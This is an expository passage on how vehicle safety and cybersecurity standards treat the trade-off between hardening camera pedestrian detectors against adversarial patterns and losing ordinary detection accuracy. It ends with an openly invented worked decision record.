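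UN Regulation 155, which applies in the EU and some other places, makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. Manufacturers must have a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and take proportionate measures against them. The word "proportionate" leaves room to reject a defence that causes more harm than it prevents, but the regulation gives no method for comparing the two.

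### Standards written for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), comes closest to covering both sides. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems in vehicles. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low residual risk. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for their own project: a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. Hazard analysis remains the job of the older standards.

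The example measures in the final draft, ISO (2024), include robust learning (hardening a detector), confidence calibration (correcting its scores) and architectural redundancy (running a second detector beside it). The list is in an informative annex, so developers do not have to use any of these measures.

The document may soon change, as ISO lists it as due for revision. ISO is also planning a series of full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, and registered the second part as a new project on 7 October 2026. That part will set general requirements, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. Two supporting reports from DIN, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026. Both are still projects, so it is not yet known whether they will include a way to compare clean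 and attacked performance.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in any industry. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), it is meant to make developers aware of risk factors, methods and constraints. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, goes further, with a first part that DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes as a set of requirements for use alongside functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, expects the series to cover in general terms how security threats affect safety. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples, and its comment period closed in April 2026.

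UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case. Pavlitska and colleagues note that it explicitly names adversarial vulnerability and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A developer could probably defend either an ordinary detector or a hardened one under UL 4600, as long as the safety case addresses objects missed both in normal conditions and under attack.

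### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the security measures must address inputs designed to make a model fail. The article does not rank the three properties. Article 9 comes closer to a rule for conflicts because it requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to find an appropriate balance between them, but it lets providers decide what that balance is.

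Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, although Pavlitska and colleagues describe automated driving as a high-risk application under the Act. Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Until it does, a carmaker's obligations come from the existing approval rules, including Regulation 155.

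The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for systems that the Act covers directly, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). These dates do not set a deadline for hardening a car's pedestrian detector.

### Attempts at a common measure

In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues proposed 50 requirements because they found that neither ISO 26262 nor Regulation 155 considered AI. The group included people from the car parts supplier ZF, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and a technical inspection company. Their seventh requirement limits the error a system may make in the worst case, whether the cause is bad weather, poor light or an adversarial attack. They strongly recommend it at every ASIL.

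A single worst-case limit is easy to audit, but it favours hardening almost regardless of how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in its worst weather and 95% under attack, and hardening changes these figures to 4% and 45%. The worst case improves, and the doubling of misses in bad weather doesn't affect it. Separate limits for natural and attacked conditions would avoid this.

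In a doctoral thesis, Piatek (2025) proposes a Weighted Safety Score that combines hazards and threats into one number, with weights that depend on the area of the vehicle. Such a score can express the trade-off, but a weight for attacks hides the judgement that is explicit in q and the severity ratio.

### A joint hazard and threat analysis

The workflow of Pavlitska and colleagues runs two established procedures side by side: hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434. They apply it to five weaknesses of neural networks in vehicles at automation level 3 or above, where the driver does not have to watch the road constantly. For lack of robustness, it works as follows:

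1. Define the system. It is a perception module that turns camera images into a list of objects, or a labelled map of the scene, for the planning software.
2. Describe what the system must do and what an attacker could compromise. The HARA starts from the function of interpreting the surroundings accurately. The TARA starts from three assets: the sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs.
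3. Identify hazards and threats. The hazard is that a manipulated input causes a misclassification, and the vehicle crashes or fails to detect something. One of the threats is the sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road.
4. Rate them. The hazard gets C3, the worst controllability rating, because a vehicle at level 4 or above has no driver to take over. The sticker has a high impact, since it could cause a crash, and a medium feasibility, since the attacker has to get close to the vehicle.
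5. Classify the risk. The HARA assigns an ASIL, and the TARA rates the sticker as a high risk.
6. Set goals and choose treatments. The safety goal is perception that withstands manipulated inputs. The treatment for the sticker is physical robustness and adversarial training.

The TARA also covers an attacker who places a crafted object in the scene, a risk treated with robust training and attack detection. Another attacker it covers slips manipulated images into the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues rate this second attack as highly feasible because such images are easy to inject, but that rating seems doubtful for a manufacturer that records and checks its own data.

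They do not mention that adversarial training can reduce nominal performance, and their description of the workflow ends with the choice of treatment. They do warn of a similar tradeoff elsewhere, noting that pruning a network to make it faster usually reduces its accuracy or robustness. Curran and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training reduces performance under normal conditions, but expect the loss to be marginal. The detector results show that it can be much larger.

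The workflow also makes the loss of nominal accuracy harder to see because it defines the hazard as a misclassification caused by an attack, which puts ordinary misses in a different row of the table. If it defined the hazard as the vehicle failing to brake for a pedestrian, both kinds of miss would count, and an increase in one could cancel a decrease in the other.

### Returning the cost to the safety analysis

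Repeating the HARA after hardening would not reveal the additional misses, because an ASIL depends on how bad an accident would be, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could prevent the harm. None of these changes when a detector misses 0.9% of pedestrians instead of 0.65%. The comparison has to take place in the SOTIF analysis, which has acceptance criteria for ordinary misses. The HARA needs an update only if hardening introduces a new hazard, such as frequent unnecessary braking.

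After the TARA selects adversarial training, the missing part of the workflow could run like this:

1. Train the hardened detector and recalibrate it.
2. Measure ordinary misses over whole approaches to pedestrians, separately for each vulnerable group and for conditions such as fog and darkness.
3. Compare the results with the limits from the SOTIF analysis.
4. If the detector exceeds a limit, weaken the hardening, choose a different defence or improve another part of the system.
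5. Repeat the TARA with the new attack success rate, and stop when both analyses accept the same version.

Suppose the limit for ordinary misses is 70 events per billion hours. Full hardening raises the rate from 65 to 90, so it fails the SOTIF analysis. Milder hardening raises the rate only to 68, but the attack then succeeds in 60% of approaches, compared with 40% under full hardening. If the TARA shows that 60% is too high, the developer needs another measure in addition to hardening, such as a second sensor.

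### Four defensible choices

**Keeping the standard detector and limiting attackers in other ways** avoids losing nominal performance. It makes most sense when ordinary misses are already close to their limit. The developer can instead spend money on access control and on protecting the sensors from attack. For sensor protection, Curran and colleagues list camera hoods, optical filters and software that looks for abnormal sensor data.

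But none of these measures stops someone from walking in front of the car in a jacket printed with an adversarial pattern. The camera has to record whatever is on the street, so a manufacturer cannot keep attackers from influencing its input. Keeping the network secret helps for a while, because patterns designed on public detectors have rarely worked on commercial cars, but a network installed in a million vehicles will probably not stay secret for the vehicles' whole service life.

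Engineers can harden the detector mildly, up to a fixed loss of clean accuracy. The first gains in robustness often reduce clean accuracy only slightly, as with Hou and Liu's classifier at the smallest perturbation limit. SLipSSD gained robustness on KITTI with no loss of clean mAP.

But this protection is against faint noise and may not help against a printed pattern. The fixed limit can also be arbitrary if, like "2 points of mAP", it isn't derived from the hazard budget. If the budget allows ordinary misses to cause 70 events per billion hours and they currently cause 65, hardening can raise that rate by at most about 8%.

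**Fully hardening the detector** is easiest to defend if people are likely to exploit a known weakness. If someone published a pattern that fooled one car model's detector, attacks on that model could become common within days. A manufacturer that had waited would have to train, test and release a new detector while its cars were exposed, and explain why it had left a known weakness in place.

However, the hardened detector's extra misses on ordinary inputs begin on the first day, whether or not anyone ever attacks. They may also fall mainly on people the detector already has trouble detecting. Hardening does not remove the weakness permanently, either. Curran and colleagues describe perception security as a game of cat and mouse in which new attacks get around each defence, and note that defences are hard to prove secure. A manufacturer could reduce the delay by preparing a hardened version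 in advance and installing it only if attacks appear. This works if the manufacturer can recognise attacks in its field data and retests the reserve version whenever the main one changes.

A vehicle can run a standard and a hardened detector side by side and brake when either reports a pedestrian, so that it misses only the people whom both miss. Suppose the standard detector misses 2% of pedestrians without an attack and 95% under attack, and the hardened one misses 4% and 45%. Together they miss at most 2% without an attack and at most 45% under attack. If their errors were independent, they would miss only 0.08% without an attack, but both use the same camera and probably similar training data, so they will often miss the same people.

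False alarms add up instead. If each detector causes one needless braking event per 100,000 km, the pair causes between one and two, depending on how often their false alarms coincide. An attacker also needs to fool only one detector to make the car brake needlessly. Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms but miss every pedestrian that either one misses, which is at least 95% of pedestrians under attack. Two detectors also need about twice the computation of one. Sharing some layers reduces this but gives them another way to fail together.

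Disagreement between the detectors is a poor sign of an attack. In the example, they disagree on at least 2% of ordinary encounters. If 3 encounters in a million involve an attack and the detectors disagree in half of these, about one disagreement in 13,000 comes from an attack. The vehicle can still slow down when the detectors disagree, since something may be there, but alerting the security team each time would be useless.

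### What is known about industry practice

Manufacturers publish little about how they make this choice. Wang and colleagues measured commercial cars' resistance to published sign attacks, but this resistance does not show that anyone hardened the detectors, because sign memory or a network unfamiliar to the attacker could have the same effect. Alagarswamy and colleagues show that at least one large supplier has worked with a government agency on audit requirements that include attacks, which is evidence of interest but does not show what is in production cars.

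Curran and colleagues describe a "find-and-fix approach" at companies that develop automated vehicles. When a vehicle encounters a new kind of crash scenario, the company collects data on it and improves the model. This suits ordinary failures that recur in similar form, but is weaker against attackers, who can design a new pattern after each fix and use it on many vehicles before the company has collected any data on it.

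### A worked decision record

The following invented record concerns a car that has a camera and a LiDAR sensor and needs to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours. An accident becomes possible only if both sensors miss the person, and the LiDAR misses one in a thousand of the people the camera misses. The hazard budget is again 100 events per billion hours, with 10 allotted to hardware faults, 70 to ordinary misses and 20 to attacks. The team considers four versions of the camera detector and assumes that between 0 and 0.3% of encounters involve an attack.

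| Version | Ordinary camera misses | Camera misses under attack | Events per billion hours at q = 0 | Events per billion hours at q = 0.3% | Needless braking per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.65% | 95% | 75 | 103 | 1.0 |
| Mildly hardened | 0.68% | 60% | 78 | 96 | 1.1 |
| Fully hardened | 0.90% | 40% | 100 | 112 | 1.4 |
| Standard and fully hardened | 0.64% | 40% | 74 | 86 | 2.3 |

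The fully hardened version exceeds the limit for ordinary misses even without attacks. The pair misses the fewest pedestrians but exceeds the car's limit of 1.5 needless braking events. The standard version exceeds the total budget when q is at the upper end of its range. Only the mildly hardened version meets every limit across that range.

This result depends heavily on the upper end of 0.3%, or one attack in about 330 encounters. The team does not believe attacks are this common today, but chose the figure to allow for a published pattern becoming popular before an update reaches the cars. If the upper end were 0.1%, the standard version would cause at most 84 events and stay within the budget. Minimax regret would then favour it too, because the break-even share is about 0.09%. The record therefore has to include who chose the upper end and why.

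The team also limits misses for three groups, because a small average loss could hide misses in those groups. The top of the 95% confidence interval must stay below the limit.

| Group | Test approaches | Standard version misses | Mildly hardened version misses | Upper estimate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 2,000 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Children | 5,000 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
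| People in dark clothing at dusk | 3,000 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The remaining entries fit on a single page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Install the mildly hardened version |
| Attacks considered | Printed patches and clothing patterns, designed with full knowledge of the network |
| Attacks not considered | Lasers, attacks on the LiDAR, and access to the car's computer, which have their own analyses |
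| Recalibration | Temperature scaling on separate recordings for day, dusk and fog, followed by a repeat of the attack tests |
| Residual risk | 78 to 96 events per billion hours, of which up to 18 come from attacks |
| Main assumption | The LiDAR misses no more than one in a thousand of the people the camera misses |

The last assumption deserves as much attention as the hardening. If the LiDAR misses one in 500 of these people, ordinary misses alone cause 136 events per billion hours, and neither the mildly hardened nor the standard version is acceptable. The assumption is probably too pessimistic for attacks, because a person in a patterned jacket may be in plain view of the LiDAR, but it may be too optimistic for ordinary misses, which often involve people partly hidden from both sensors.

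Several people have to sign because no single discipline covers the whole decision. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines eight roles for secure machine learning, from business stakeholder to security operations engineer, but none is a safety engineer. In this record, the SOTIF lead signs for the ordinary misses and group limits, and the cybersecurity lead signs for the attack tests and the range of q. An assessor who reports to neither lead checks the evidence. The manager who releases the car for production accepts the residual risk by name.

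The team reviews the decision once a year and whenever one of the following happens:

- A new pattern hides pedestrians from the camera in more than two thirds of approaches, which at q = 0.3% would use up the whole allowance for attacks.
- Field data suggest that more than one encounter in 300 involves an attack.
- Misses in any of the three groups exceed their limit, or the camera and LiDAR miss the same person more often than assumed.
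- The manufacturer retrains the detector, changes the camera or allows the car to drive in a new kind of area.
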